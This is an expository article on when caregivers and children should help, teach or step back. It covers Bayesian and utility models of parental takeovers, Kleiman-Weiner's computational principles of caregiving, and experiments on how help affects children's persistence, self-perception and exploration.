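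Part of that gap could come from the choice of tasks. In earlier studies, children had completed 99% of the dressing actions and all of the puzzles, so parents could hardly guess too high, and even unbiased parents who made ordinary errors would seem to underestimate their children. The time estimates are more convincing because they could have been wrong in either direction. After learning that children of this age could do both tasks alone, parents guessed that the dressing would take 5.5 minutes on average and the puzzles 5.2. The true times were 2.8 and 2.3 minutes. So parents expected children to take about twice as long as they did, whereas in the fitted model, a parent who rates the child 4 out of 5 on a 20-second strap expects it to take 20 times as long as it does.

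In a second study, 30 parents made their estimates and then watched their own child do the tasks. They again guessed too low, but parents who expected less tended to have slower children. They seem to have known how their child compared with others and foreseen the struggle, without realising that the child would get through it.

In the takeover model, even a modest underestimate of a child's chance of success can make a parent much more likely to take over. Suppose the child succeeds on half of all attempts, and the rewards and cost are the same as in the first example. A parent who starts from Beta(1, 1) takes over after three failures, which happens 12.5% of the time. A parent who starts from Beta(1, 3) puts the chance of success at 25% and takes over after one failure, which happens 50% of the time.

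The mistake can also perpetuate itself. After that one failure, the second parent's belief is Beta(1, 4), an estimate of 20%. If the parent holds this belief the next morning, the estimate is below the threshold, so the parent takes over immediately and sees no further attempts that might correct it. Seeing a single success would change the belief to Beta(2, 4), or 33%, and the parent would then wait until the fourth failure. The model leaves out the value of learning this because it treats each task as the last one.

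Parents who had to watch without touching anything seemed to learn from it. In the study with 30 parents, 40% mentioned unprompted that their child was more competent than they had realised, and 37% said they intended to allow more independence. Whether they did so at home is unknown.

The same paper has evidence on teaching, an option the takeover model leaves out. A parent who doubts that the child can fasten the strap could talk the child through it instead of taking over. Among the 60 parents in the hockey experiment, those who rated their child as less capable took over more and gave less praise, but gave neither more nor fewer instructions and hints. In a separate group of 49 parents with puzzles, lower ratings were again associated with more takeovers, but the association was weaker. These parents also rated their child afterwards, so the puzzle result doesn't show whether the low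 opinions or the takeovers came first.

It is harder to show that parents are wrong about the reward. Researchers can compare a parent's estimate of skill with what the child does, but they have no comparable measure of how much fastening a shinguard unaided is worth to a four-year-old. Parents take over less often after reading a note about learning, which shows that they respond to the idea. They may have undervalued the learning before they read the note, or overvalued it afterwards because a museum told them it was important.

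Some parents may also take over often because of a real cost rather than a mistake. In SRCD's *Parents' involvement in learning*, a conference session on how much parents should help, Shachnai presented evidence from four datasets that parents with lower incomes take over more, potentially because of stress. Gopnik and colleagues mention ongoing research into whether such parents see the costs differently. If a parent has less time to spare, $r_c$ is higher, and the earlier example of a rushed morning shows how much that can matter. Another ten minutes before work may do such a parent more good than a note about learning. The hockey experiment provides little evidence about this, since the parents in it had a median income of $175,000.

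### The child decides too

The takeover model treats the child as something like a weighted coin that the parent watches, but children also decide whether to keep going. *Dyadic Decisions About Effort* (Leonard and Shachnai, 2026) presents a child's persistence as the result of decisions by both child and caregiver. The child asks "can I do this?" and "is it worth the effort?", and the caregiver's behaviour shapes the answers. The caregiver acts on beliefs about the same two questions, and those beliefs depend partly on what the child does.

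*How Kids Learn the Power of Persistence*, a teaching column from the Association for Psychological Science, gives the example of three-year-old Hana, who is struggling to zip up her winter jacket while her father waits to leave. If he does it for her, Hana may conclude that she can't. Next time she stands there passively, and he concludes that she isn't good at zips yet. He has lowered his estimate of her skill without seeing her fail again. She has only stopped trying, partly because he took over.

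This is a problem for the Bayesian updating in the takeover model, which treats a failure as evidence about a skill the parent doesn't affect. If a takeover also makes the child less willing to try, as a 2021 experiment by Leonard and colleagues suggests, then the parent is partly causing the failures. A parent who followed the model without allowing for this influence would become more and more confident that the child lacks the skill, while helping to make that true.

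The loop can also encourage effort. In APS's other example, four-year-old Jordan opens a LEGO set for ages eight and up. If his mother praises his first careful steps, he may infer that she thinks he can do it, and so try harder. His effort then gives her a reason to revise her doubts. But the set may still be too hard for him. *Dyadic Decisions About Effort* starts from the premise that children cannot and should not persist at everything, so a mother who steps in after an hour of tears isn't necessarily making a mistake.

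The joint account is a theory based on experiments that tested its links separately, such as what children infer when an adult takes over and how parents' expectations affect what parents do. These experiments did not follow the same families long enough to observe the whole loop, and Leonard and Shachnai list the long-term effects of takeovers on children's persistence as a topic for future research.

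## Counting the learner's later independence

In the takeover model, a parent decides about one task at a time. Max Kleiman-Weiner, a cognitive scientist at the University of Washington who helped build that model, also models care over a longer period in *Computational Principles of Caregiving* (2024). He defines caring actions as those that maximise the learner's utility later, when the learner has to act alone.

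### Two periods

The version that Gopnik and colleagues summarise is a Markov decision process, which is like a POMDP except that the decision-maker can see the true state. It has a developmental phase, when the caregiver and the learner are together, and an autonomous phase, when the caregiver has gone and the learner has to manage alone. Kleiman-Weiner argues that existing models of helping can undermine the learner's autonomy because they maximise the learner's immediate utility.

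Reduced to one line (a simplification, in notation that isn't Kleiman-Weiner's), the caregiver chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$E[V(\theta') \mid \theta, a]$$

Here $\theta$ (theta) is what the learner knows and can do at the start, $\theta'$ is what they know and can do when the caregiver leaves, and $V(\theta')$ is the utility they can then expect on their own.

The formula leaves out how the learner fares while the caregiver is still there. Tying a friend's shoe today counts only if it affects what the friend can do later. Meals and bandages still count, because the learner has to reach the second period in good shape. But a caregiver who followed the formula strictly would accept a miserable childhood in exchange for a slightly more capable adult, which few parents would call care. The Jacobs Foundation's profile *Max Kleiman-Weiner* describes a milder aim, in which caregivers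 balance immediate intervention against long-term autonomy. The simplest way to do that is to add the learner's utility in the two periods.

According to Kleiman-Weiner, the model helps explain why some exposure to manageable risks may prepare a learner better than complete protection. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a cut finger counts as 10 units of harm. Using a sharp knife while a parent watches carries a 2% risk of a cut, so the expected harm is 0.2. If that practice keeps the risk at 2% each of the five times the child later uses a knife alone, those uses add 1, and the total expected harm is 1.2. A child whose parent never allowed the knife might have a 10% risk each of those five times, for a total expected harm of 5.

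The same idea applies in old age, where Kleiman-Weiner says the emphasis shifts from enhancing a person's capacity to preserving it. If a carer buttons an old man's shirt every morning because he is slow at it, the man may end up with a lower $\theta'$ than if he had kept doing it himself.

### Why the best care is hard to compute

Kleiman-Weiner describes the best strategies as generally intractable, meaning that finding them takes too much computation in all but simple cases. A caregiver with three options on each of 20 occasions has about 3.5 billion possible sequences of help to compare, before considering how the learner might respond. The caregiver could work backwards from the end, as in the takeover model, if a single number summed up the learner's skill. But no single number captures a child's knowledge, and the caregiver can't see that knowledge directly. The caregiver also has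 to guess which tasks the child will face years later.

It is also hard to say when care should end. *Value Internalization* (2024) models a caregiver who rewards a learning agent for behaving correctly. The agent builds an internal model of those rewards, which keeps it from unlearning the behaviour once the caregiver has left. Further feedback can make the internal model more accurate, but it takes effort from the caregiver and may delay the time when the learner becomes productive. By the logic of marginal utility, the learner is ready to leave when the benefit of another round of feedback is too small to justify the effort and delay. The learner can only weakly estimate that benefit because the future is uncertain. The paper suggests that cultural evolution could at least yield an estimate of the average benefit, since a society raises many learners and sees how they turn out.

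Kleiman-Weiner proposes several approximations, some from machine learning. *Curriculum design* means choosing which tasks a learner meets and in what order, so that each prepares the learner for the next. *Safe exploration* lets the learner try things where mistakes do little damage. A caregiver can shape the environment to allow this, for example by putting sharp knives on a high shelf and leaving blunt ones within reach.

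*Empowerment* is a measure of how much someone can influence what happens next. In the usual definition, it is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

where $I$ is the information that the person's action $A$ carries about the next state $S'$, starting from state $s$. When chance plays no part, this is just the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can bring about. Suppose a friend who can fasten only Velcro can wear one of the four pairs of shoes by the door. Once the friend learns to tie laces, all four are available, and empowerment rises from 0 to 2 bits.

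A caregiver can increase empowerment without knowing which shoes the friend will want. Alison Gopnik, the psychologist who opened the symposium, distinguishes three forms of care. A carer can serve a person's interests as the carer sees them, serve them as the person sees them, or give the person enough resources to fulfil their own goals. Increasing empowerment fits the third form. However, empowerment counts useless options along with useful ones, so learning to wear each pair on the wrong feet would add another bit of empowerment.

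### Knowledge the learner will use again

*Preparing a learner for an independent future* (Sundar, Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) models a caregiver who may accept a setback now because of what the learner will find out from it. For example, a parent might let a child fail in a game so that the child learns the value of perseverance. Unlike the child in the takeover model, the learner solves a POMDP, choosing actions while unsure about the world. The caregiver predicts how the learner's beliefs will lead to choices, then changes those beliefs in ways that will be valuable later.

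For instance, a new pupil needs tape. A classmate could fetch it in one minute, or let the pupil look through the cupboards for four minutes and learn where everything is. If that knowledge saves a minute on each later search, the pupil makes up the three extra minutes after three searches and saves time on every search after that. If the pupil is changing schools tomorrow, the classmate should fetch the tape.

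Sundar and colleagues report that participants favoured improving the learner's knowledge over immediate efficiency, but only when the knowledge had future value. That condition is the more informative part of the result, because people who simply approve of teaching, or who think some hardship is good for anyone, would have favoured knowledge whether or not it had future value.

The result comes from a one-paragraph conference abstract that gives no sample size, ages or effect sizes. The participants were presumably adults, so the result is not evidence about children. The abstract also does not report how far people's preferences shifted. Its wording fits a change from a slight preference for efficiency to a slight preference for knowledge as well as it fits a complete reversal.

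### The three options over many occasions

The shoe example compared the three options over three mornings. A similar calculation can compare them over any number of later occasions. The numbers are invented, and the calculation is not part of Kleiman-Weiner's model or any other published one.

Each success is worth 10 to the learner. If the helper does the task, the learner bears a cost of 1 and learns nothing. Being taught costs the learner 4 and always works. Struggling alone costs 9 and works 8 times in 10. Later, a learner who has the skill gets 9 on each occasion, and one who lacks it gets 0. Over $n$ later occasions, the totals are as follows:

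| Option | Total | $n=0$ | $n=1$ | $n=2$ | $n=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | $9$ | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Teaching | $6 + 9n$ | 6 | 15 | 24 | 96 |
| Stepping back | $-1 + 7.2n$ | −1 | 6.2 | 13.4 | 71 |

Doing the task for the learner is best only if they will never need the skill again. If they will need it at least once more, teaching is better, and if they will need it at least twice more, even stepping back is better than doing the task.

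Stepping back never overtakes teaching, though. It starts 7 behind and loses another 1.8 with every later occasion, because one learner in five struggles and comes away without the skill. Teaching also comes first if we ignore the first period, as the strict version of Kleiman-Weiner's aim would. The totals are then 0 for doing the task for the learner, $9n$ for teaching and $7.2n$ for stepping back. Even if struggling carried no penalty, stepping back would reach only 80 at $n = 10$, compared with 96 for teaching. So caring about a learner's later independence is a good reason to stop doing things for the learner, but not yet a reason to withhold a lesson.

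### When stepping back comes out ahead

Stepping back could still win if learners get something from discovering a skill that they don't get from a lesson. Call this extra benefit $d$ per later occasion, for learners who succeed. Stepping back is then better than teaching when

$$-1 + 0.8(9 + d)n > 6 + 9n$$

At $n = 10$, $d$ has to be more than about 3.1, and it has to be more than 2.25 however many occasions follow. These thresholds are high, because a taught learner already gets 9 out of a possible 10, and a discovered skill that took no effort to use would add only 1. The rest would have to come from something else, such as pride or a better chance with other problems.

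Lessons can make children explore less, as the toy experiments suggested and as Sierksma and Shutts note in *The unintended negative consequences of help in childhood* (2025). This supports a positive $d$ for toys that do more than the teacher demonstrated, but it isn't evidence that knowing how to tie a shoe is worth a third more, every later morning, to a child who worked it out than to one who was taught.

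The threshold is so high partly because the helper in this calculation never returns. A helper could instead let the learner try, then teach the one in five who fail. Everyone would then learn the skill, at an average cost of 9 for the struggle and 0.8 for the occasional lesson, so the total is $0.2 + 9n$. This is only 5.8 less than teaching at once, however large $n$ is. At $n = 10$, a $d$ of about 0.7 would close the gap, and a skill that was slightly easier to use could provide that much. The two older children who left the harder toy for a friend to figure out would have had a much stronger case if they had planned to come back and teach the friend if necessary.

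Teaching also looks good here because every lesson is assumed to work. If a lesson works with probability $s$, and a learner whose lesson fails never gets the skill, the total for teaching becomes $10s - 4 + 9ns$. At $n = 10$, stepping back is better once $s$ falls below 0.75. When one six-year-old explains a knot to another, the lesson may well fail more than one time in four.

The remaining case involves the helper's own effort. Suppose teaching also takes 4 units of effort from the helper, doing the task takes 1 and stepping back takes none. With $n = 10$, the helper's formula gives $96\rho - 4$ for teaching, $9\rho - 1$ for doing the task and $71\rho$ for stepping back. Stepping back is best for any helper whose $\rho$ is positive but below 0.16, meaning one who cares about the learner a little but not enough to teach.

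A child who watches a friend struggle may care very little about the friend, or may care a great deal and believe that the friend will gain from working it out. An observer can't tell which from the child's inaction alone. Doing the task and teaching are at least some evidence of concern, because they take effort that stepping back does not.

### Overriding a request

A child who steps back for a friend's sake has to put what the friend will need later ahead of what the friend wants now. Experiments on paternalistic helping, such as Martin and Olson's with the broken cup, test part of that ability. Their paper, *When kids know better* (2013), also reports that three-year-olds warned an adult who was about to use an object unsuited to the goal. Warning the adult is closer to teaching than to doing the task, because the adult still has to act on the information.

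But the adult with the broken cup wanted a drink all along, and the children only corrected a mistake about how to get one. *What You Want Versus What's Good for You* (Martin, Lin and Olson, 2016) reports the experiment with chocolate and carrots, which came closer to a conflict between what someone wants now and what is good for them later. Five-year-olds watched a recorded video of a child, Benjamin or Simone, and were told that the child was in another room and would receive whatever they sent. Benjamin asked for chocolate. In one version, his mother then reminded him that chocolate always makes him really sick, and he agreed. In the other, she mentioned only that he had been sick the week before. Each participant then sent him either chocolate or carrots.

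| Alternative to chocolate | Sent chocolate when it was harmless | Sent chocolate when it would make him sick |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit snacks | 15 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Carrots | 17 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

A utility model can reproduce the whole table. Suppose chocolate is worth 10 to Benjamin and getting sick subtracts 6, leaving 4. The chocolate is then worse than fruit snacks worth 8 but better than carrots worth 2. When the chocolate is harmless, it is worth the full 10 and is better than either. On this reading, the children weighed the later harm against the immediate pleasure without treating either as decisive.

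When the other child asked for carrots, 15 of 20 children sent carrots, so they weren't just sending what they would have liked to eat themselves. But only 4 of the 15 who refused to send harmful chocolate mentioned, when explaining their choice, that it might make the recipient sick. Martin and colleagues point out that children may have wanted to avoid blame, or expected more gratitude from someone who stayed well.

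A five-year-old knows what being sick is like, and the sickness would come soon after eating the chocolate. It is much harder for a child to imagine a friend who can't tie a shoe next winter. The children also had to send one of the snacks, so the experiment shows which one they would choose to give, but not whether they would ever choose to give nothing.

There is some evidence that adults hold back help for someone's own good. Martin and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which Sibicky, Schroeder and Dovidio led adults to feel empathy for a person. These adults were less likely to help with a difficult task if helping now would harm the person in the long run. If children reacted the same way, empathy for a struggling classmate would lead them to send fewer answers, whereas the pity explanation for the quiz results predicts that they would send more.

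### Judging a caregiver who refuses

Researchers have more often asked children what they think of an adult who goes against a child's wishes. In the master's thesis *Children’s Normative Evaluations of Pro- and Anti-Autonomy Decisions*, Morrow (2023) told 113 children aged four to nine about a child who wanted one of two snacks or playgrounds. One caregiver granted the wish, and a second caregiver chose the other option. The children rated how right and fair each decision was on a scale from 1 to 6.

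When neither option was better for the child in the story, overriding the child's wish scored 2.2 and granting it scored 5.6. When the other option was, for example, healthier, and the child wanted to be healthy but didn't know which option was healthier, overriding the wish scored 4.5 and granting it scored 3.5. Participants still expected the child to be happier with the caregiver who granted the wish, and to like that caregiver more, so they could evidently separate what is good for someone from what that person will enjoy. The ratings did not change detectably with age, and a group of 100 adults showed the same pattern.

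Morrow also asked participants what they would decide themselves. About 70% of the children said they would override the wish when doing so was better for the child in the story, compared with 16% when it made no difference. The 70% is far more than the 5 of 20 who sent carrots in place of harmful chocolate. But Morrow's participants only had to say what they would do, and the child in the story had less to lose because the snacks differed mainly in colour. In the chocolate study, Benjamin also knew that chocolate made him sick and wanted it anyway.

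Tompkins and Powell's *Early Evaluations of Caregivers Who Help and Hinder Safe and Dangerous Goals* (2025) used stories with more obvious danger. A baby wanted to play with either a basket of toys or a basket of tools and sharp objects, and his mother either brought him closer or carried him away in distress. Across two experiments, eighty children aged four and five rated the mother from 0 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

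| What the mother did | Age 4, at a museum | Age 4, online | Age 5, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brought the baby to the toys | 4.59 | 4.42 | 4.54 |
| Carried the baby away from the toys | 1.06 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Brought the baby to the sharp objects | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Carried the baby away from the sharp objects | 3.09 | 3.46 | 4.42 |

Even the four-year-olds strongly disapproved of a mother who helped her baby reach the sharp objects, so they did not judge help only by whether the baby got what he wanted. They were less sure about the mother who carried him away. The museum group's average of 3.09 is not reliably above the midpoint of 2.5, and only the five-year-olds clearly approved. Tompkins and Powell suggest that the younger children may have struggled to imagine an accident that didn't happen, or may have paid more attention to the crying baby.

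A parent who lets a child struggle with a zip has both of these problems. The child is upset now, and the benefit, being able to zip a jacket alone, isn't visible yet. In a final pair of stories, the baby wanted balloons, and nothing in the story indicated whether they were safe. The 29 children who thought balloons were unsafe gave no consistent rating to the mother who took her baby away from the balloons. Tompkins and Powell suspect that these children doubted their own judgment when the mother acted against it. If four- and five-year-olds approve of a refusal only when the danger is as obvious as a pair of scissors, a gain in skill may well be too subtle for them.

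The age trend is similar for requests that wouldn't serve the asker's purpose. In Yang and Liberman's experiments with the broken cup, older children were more likely than younger ones to rate handing over the intact cup as more helpful than obeying the request. They also list three circumstances in which earlier studies found that children think it more acceptable to refuse help: a more distant relationship, a heavy burden on the helper and a risk from helping. They don't list the learner's chance to become independent.

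All of this concerns adults who stop a child or choose something else for the child. Judging an adult who withholds help so that a child can learn is a separate matter. Powell's part of Gopnik and colleagues' summary says that caregivers must sometimes withhold help to foster autonomy. It presents judging such adults as a topic for research on how children come to recognise good intentions, but gives no results.

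### Children's own choice to step back

There is very little evidence that children step back for a learner's benefit. The quizmasters had to send either a hint or an answer, so they could not choose to give no help. Children in the six-culture study were free to leave a peer alone with the closed box, but those who did may have been shy, unsure what to do or not very interested. The two children who left a harder toy for a friend are the clearest case, but they were choosing which toy to teach, so the friend was going to get a lesson anyway.

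Children seem to understand that unrequested help can upset someone competent, which is one reason to hold back. In *Intuitions about prosocial backfiring*, Parece, Ullman and Schulz (2025) told six stories each to 60 children aged four to seven. In each story, someone struggled with a task and a peer helped without being asked. The person struggling was either an expert, such as someone who kicked a football every day, or a complete beginner. Six- and seven-year-olds expected the expert to be more upset by the help. Four- and five-year-olds did not reliably distinguish experts from beginners as the researchers had intended, but they did expect more upset from characters they themselves considered more competent. The younger children's result is less secure because 13 of the 43 tested were excluded for failing the practice questions or otherwise not meeting the inclusion criteria.

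The older children did not think the help would be very upsetting. On a scale from 0 to 3, their ratings averaged 0.9 for the experts and 0.5 for the beginners. The scale had no option for being glad of the help.

A child who wanted to avoid giving offence would leave competent learners alone and help the others. In the calculation above, competent learners also lose least when a helper steps back, because they are the most likely to succeed. Such a child could therefore make the right choice without considering what the learner will be able to do later. But it is unknown whether young children ever hesitate to help because they fear upsetting someone, and Parece and colleagues list this as a question for future work.

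Researchers could test why children hold back by making holding back take effort. They could tell a child that a machine is about to finish a peer's puzzle, and that the child can stop it only by pressing a button repeatedly. Some peers would have ten more puzzles to solve alone, and the rest would have none. Children who don't care would let the machine finish, and those worried about giving offence would press about equally for both groups. Only children thinking of the peer's later independence would press more for a peer with ten puzzles to go.

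## What help does to the learner's motivation and standing

The calculations so far cover only what learners know, what they achieve, how hard they have to work and the pleasure of solving something alone. Help can also change whether a learner tries the next task, how capable they feel and what other people think of them. Any of these effects can change whether it is better to do the task for the learner, teach them or step back.

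### After a takeover

In a 2021 experiment by Leonard and colleagues, American four- and five-year-olds worked on puzzles. After a while, an experimenter either solved the puzzles for them or taught them with hints and questions. Each child then got a wooden box that, unknown to them, was impossible to open. Children gave up on the box sooner if the experimenter had solved the puzzles for them than if the experimenter had taught them.

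In *Here, Let Me Do It for You*, the adult who took over said, "this is hard, why don't I just do it for you". A child who heard that might have lost confidence, but might also have decided that the tasks in this room were too hard, or that the adult would soon step in again. Giving up early on this box did no harm, since nobody could open it, but the children didn't know that.

In the earlier comparison over many occasions, doing the task was worth 9 to the learner however often the skill came up again, because a learner without the skill gets 0 later anyway. Giving up sooner on that one skill would therefore cost nothing more. But the box had nothing to do with the puzzles, so a takeover may also affect tasks the helper never touched. If it lowers the learner's chance of trying each of $m$ other tasks by $t$, and trying one is worth $v$ on average, doing the task is worth

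$$9 - m\,t\,v$$

With 20 other tasks worth 5 each and a drop of 10 percentage points (invented numbers), the total is −1, so the learner would have been better off without the help. If the effect wears off after two tasks, the total is 8. The experiment measured persistence only on the box, so it can't show which case is closer to the truth.

### Hints can discourage too

*Here, Let Me Do It for You*, by Jellie Sierksma and Eddie Brummelman, reports three experiments that make it less certain that a helper who cares about children's motivation should teach rather than take over. The researchers gave 619 children in the Netherlands, aged seven to nine, six puzzles that involved finding the missing piece of a pattern. They told every child that he or she had got three right, whatever the real score. The children also heard that a researcher had looked at their answers and decided whether they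 needed the correct answer, a hint or no help for the seventh puzzle. None of them had asked for help.

| Compared with children who got no help | After the answer | After a hint |
|---|---|---|
| "I am good at" the task (1 to 6) | 0.32 lower | 0.29 lower |
| Liking for the task (1 to 6) | 0.24 lower | 0.10 lower (not reliable) |
| How much help they thought they needed (1 to 6) | 0.81 higher | 0.72 higher |
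| Hard puzzles chosen afterwards, out of 4 (third experiment only) | 0.78 fewer | 0.73 fewer |

The first three rows combine all the experiments. Hints and answers lowered children's opinion of their own ability by nearly the same modest amount, about 0.3 standard deviations. Children in the first experiment were also asked whether they could still learn new things in the task, and help did not detectably change this belief.

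Children disliked getting the answer more than getting a hint. About 26% of those who got the answer later misreported what help they had received, compared with 12% of those who got a hint and 5% of those who got no help. Of the 202 children who got the answer, 32 said they had received no help. Sierksma and Brummelman suspect that shame explains this, but they did not measure it. Some children may also have already spotted the missing piece and so not thought of the answer as help.

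The experiments gave inconsistent results. In the first, at a science museum, both kinds of help lowered children's opinion of their ability. In the second, over Zoom during the pandemic, help made no detectable difference to children's opinion of themselves or to the puzzles they chose. In the third, back at the museum, children's opinion of their ability at the task did not reliably differ, but the published figures imply that they chose about 2.3 hard puzzles after no help and only 1.5 or 1.6 after an answer or a hint. Sierksma and Brummelman attribute the lack of effects in the second experiment to distraction and webcams. That is possible, but the drop in hard puzzles appeared in only one of the two experiments that tested for it.

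Neither kind of help reliably changed how long children worked on an unsolvable puzzle. This conflicts with the result for the wooden box, though these children were older and received the help through a computer. Sierksma and Brummelman point out that children who have a helpful adult beside them may stop trying because they expect more help.

The comparison group is a bigger problem. Children who got no help had just learned that half their answers were wrong, and then heard that the researcher thought they needed no help, which is a compliment. Some of the gap in the table may therefore come from encouragement in this group rather than discouragement in the other two. Adding a group that went straight on to the seventh puzzle, without being told whether they needed help, would show how much.

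The adult's judgement may also explain why hints and answers had such similar effects. Both groups heard that an adult had judged them to need help, and the help they then received differed for only one puzzle. So telling a child "you need help" may do more harm than the hint itself. But teaching usually begins with a judgement like this, so a helper can't assume that teaching won't harm motivation.

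How much discouragement would it take to make stepping back the better choice? In the earlier comparison, teaching was worth $6 + 9n$ over $n$ later occasions and stepping back was worth $-1 + 7.2n$. If an unrequested lesson makes the learner skip a share $t$ of those occasions, teaching is worth

$$6 + 9(1 - t)n$$

With ten later occasions, this is less than the 71 for stepping back when $t$ is above 28%. In the third experiment, hints cut the number of hard puzzles children chose by about 31%. That drop would be just enough to favor stepping back if it lasted through all ten occasions, but the children chose their puzzles within minutes of getting the hint, so the experiment didn't test whether it lasts.

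### What help suggests about ability

Help may lower children's confidence because they know that adults tend to help people who are struggling. From an early age, children see help as a sign that another child is less able. In a 1990 experiment by Graham and Barker, children saw a teacher give one boy a hint on a maths problem and walk past another. Six-year-olds thought the boy who got the hint was less smart, but younger children did not.

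Sierksma and Shutts, in *When Helping Hurts* (2020), found the same inference in children aged four to six. Their cartoons showed two groups of children working on a difficult puzzle while an expert helped one group and only watched the other. Most of the 44 children asked which group was smarter picked the one that got no help. Another 45 children were asked which group was nicer and favoured neither, so help had not made a group look worse in every way. However, the expert told the helped group that they looked as if they needed help and told the other group that they didn't, so the children could have been repeating the expert's opinion rather than inferring anything from the help.

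Children were less sure what this meant for a newcomer in the same colour shirt. When 55 children had to choose which newcomer was smarter, they picked the one from the unhelped group 69% of the time. When 72 other children could also answer "the same", that was their most common answer, and they showed no reliable preference between the newcomers.

Help can suggest to children that a task is hard, as well as that the learner is less competent. In one study in *Young children use offers of help to infer relative task difficulty* (Conine-Nakano, Marie-Rose and colleagues, 2025), four- to six-year-olds judged a student who was offered help to be less competent than one who wasn't. In another, they tended to rate a task as harder if a student had received help with it.

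Bayes' rule shows how the two conclusions compete. Suppose half of all children are good at puzzles, and an adult steps in to help 20% of the good ones and 60% of the others. The probability that a child who gets help is good at puzzles is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 0.25$$

If the adult leaves a child alone, the probability that the child is good at the puzzle rises from 50% to 67%, so not being helped can be a compliment. If the puzzle is so hard that the adult helps 60% of the children who are good at it and 90% of the others, getting help lowers the probability only to 40%. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Children's Competence Evaluations of the Group that Received Help*, found a similar pattern in 120 four- and five-year-olds who had tried a puzzle themselves. The children rated a group that received help as less competent even when they thought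 the puzzle was hard, but they judged it less harshly in that case.

If the adult gives everyone the same hint, the probability stays at 50%, because the hint doesn't depend on who is struggling. This suggests that a teacher could avoid much of the discouragement by giving hints to the whole class, a possibility Sierksma and Brummelman raise as a question for future research.

### When learners believe the verdict

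A learner who applies the same reasoning to themselves may choose different tasks. Bass, Mahaffey and Bonawitz (2021), in *Do You Know What I Know?*, model the choice between games with a simple formula:

$$E = R \times \hat{p}$$

Here $R$ is the number of points a child can earn in a game, and $\hat{p}$ is the child's own estimate of the chance of success. That estimate depends partly on what a teacher says about the game and on whether the teacher judges the child's ability correctly.

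Bass and colleagues had 60 children aged six to eight play memory games over Zoom. A prerecorded teacher then appeared to see either the child's true results or results that were too good or too bad. She offered three new games, which she described as not hard enough, just right and much too hard for the child. Children leaned towards harder games when she had underestimated them and easier ones when she had overestimated them, evidently correcting for her mistake. An unrequested hint should therefore do less damage if the learner knows that the helper hasn't seen their work, although this experiment did not involve hints.

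We can add effort to the model by assuming that a learner tries a task only when $\hat{p}R$, the estimated chance of success times its value, is greater than $C$, the effort of trying. If success is worth 10 and the effort is 4 on the same scale, the learner must believe that the chance of success is above 40%. A learner whose true chance is 50% would gain 1 on average from each attempt. But if unrequested help lowers the learner's estimate to 35%, the learner stops trying and has no successes that could correct the estimate. Parents who take over too early can also keep underestimating a child because they don't see the child succeed.

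### Looking incompetent

Even learners who stay confident may worry about what others think of them. Scientific American's *Why Kids Are Afraid to Ask for Help* reports that children as young as seven may hesitate to ask questions in school because they worry that classmates will think they are "stupid". In a utility model, this worry is a *social cost*, $S$, subtracted from the value of being helped. If help would save a learner 3 units of effort but $S$ is 4, the learner will prefer to struggle without it, even when helping would burden no one else.

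Help can also offend, particularly if the learner didn't need it. One way to represent this is to let the social cost depend on how far the helper seems to underestimate the learner:

$$S = k\,(p_{\text{self}} - p_{\text{helper}})$$

The first probability is the learner's own estimate of their chance of success, the second is the estimate implied by the helper's offer, and $k$ is how much the learner minds the difference. $S$ is zero when the helper's estimate is higher. An expert who puts their chance at 95% should mind an offer that implies 25%, but a beginner who puts theirs at 10% has no reason to mind the same offer.

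When Parece and colleagues told children stories about unrequested help, the children likewise expected more competent characters to be more upset. The four- and five-year-olds' answers were less clear, perhaps because they often misjudged who was a beginner. They rated the character meant to be a beginner as equal to the helper 31% of the time, compared with 8% for the six- and seven-year-olds. Children of either age more often answered "not upset" when they thought the person struggling was less competent than the helper.

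The stories did not specify what kind of help the character would get. Parece and colleagues suggest that taking over might offend more than offering a strategy, but that explaining a task to someone who already knows how to do it could be especially condescending. For example, an expert footballer who has just missed a goal may well prefer a friend who fetches the ball to one who explains how to kick it.

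### When a lesson ends the search

Teaching can also discourage exploration in learners who feel capable. In *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 preschoolers a toy made of coloured pipes that could squeak, light up, play music and show a reversed mirror image. Before playing with it, different children saw an adult do different things.

| What the adult did | Playing time | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found, out of 3 |
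|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeaker | 119 seconds | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| Taught the squeaker, then had to rush off | 180 seconds | 5.3 | 1.30 |
| Set off the squeaker as if by accident | 133 seconds | 5.9 | 1.20 |
| Showed nothing | 206 seconds | 6.2 | 1.15 |

Children who got the full lesson explored least, although the adult encouraged everyone to figure out how the toy worked. Bonawitz and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why a lesson on one function suggests that there are no others. Suppose a child initially thinks the toy is equally likely to have one function or several. A teacher would always stop after one function if the toy had only one, but would stop there only 10% of the time if it had more. After the lesson, the child should put the chance of finding another function at 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. If the teacher has to rush off, she would have stopped after one function in either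 case, so the chance stays at 50%.

Overhearing a lesson can have the same effect. In a second experiment, with 64 preschoolers, children who heard the adult teach another child found an average of 0.75 other functions, compared with 1.31 for those who heard the adult teach their parent. Bonawitz and colleagues think the children assumed that another child needed to know the same things as they did, while a grown-up might not. They acknowledge that the children may also have paid less attention when the pupil was their parent.

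The earlier formula for the gain from teaching represented the loss from this narrowed search as $q_2R_2$, the chance of finding a second function multiplied by its worth. The table allows a rough comparison of this loss with the lesson's gain. Children who got the full lesson knew the squeaker and found 0.72 other functions on average, for a total of 1.72. Children who saw nothing found 1.15 of the other three, so if the squeaker was about as easy to find as those, they found roughly 1.53 of the four. By this estimate, the full lesson was slightly better than no lesson. Children whose teacher rushed off did better than either group, with 2.3 functions, so the best lesson for this toy was one that taught something without seeming complete.

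Bonawitz and colleagues don't think there is a general answer to whether the benefits of instruction outweigh the loss. They suggest that letting the learner investigate first could preserve some of the discoveries. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* tested something similar with 148 preschoolers in Hungary. An adult either demonstrated one function of a new toy or let the child find one, and then told some of the children that this was how to play with it. Among the children who were told this, those who had watched a demonstration went on to try 4.4 kinds of action, and those who had found the function themselves tried 5.8. Children who weren't told this tried about 6 in both cases.

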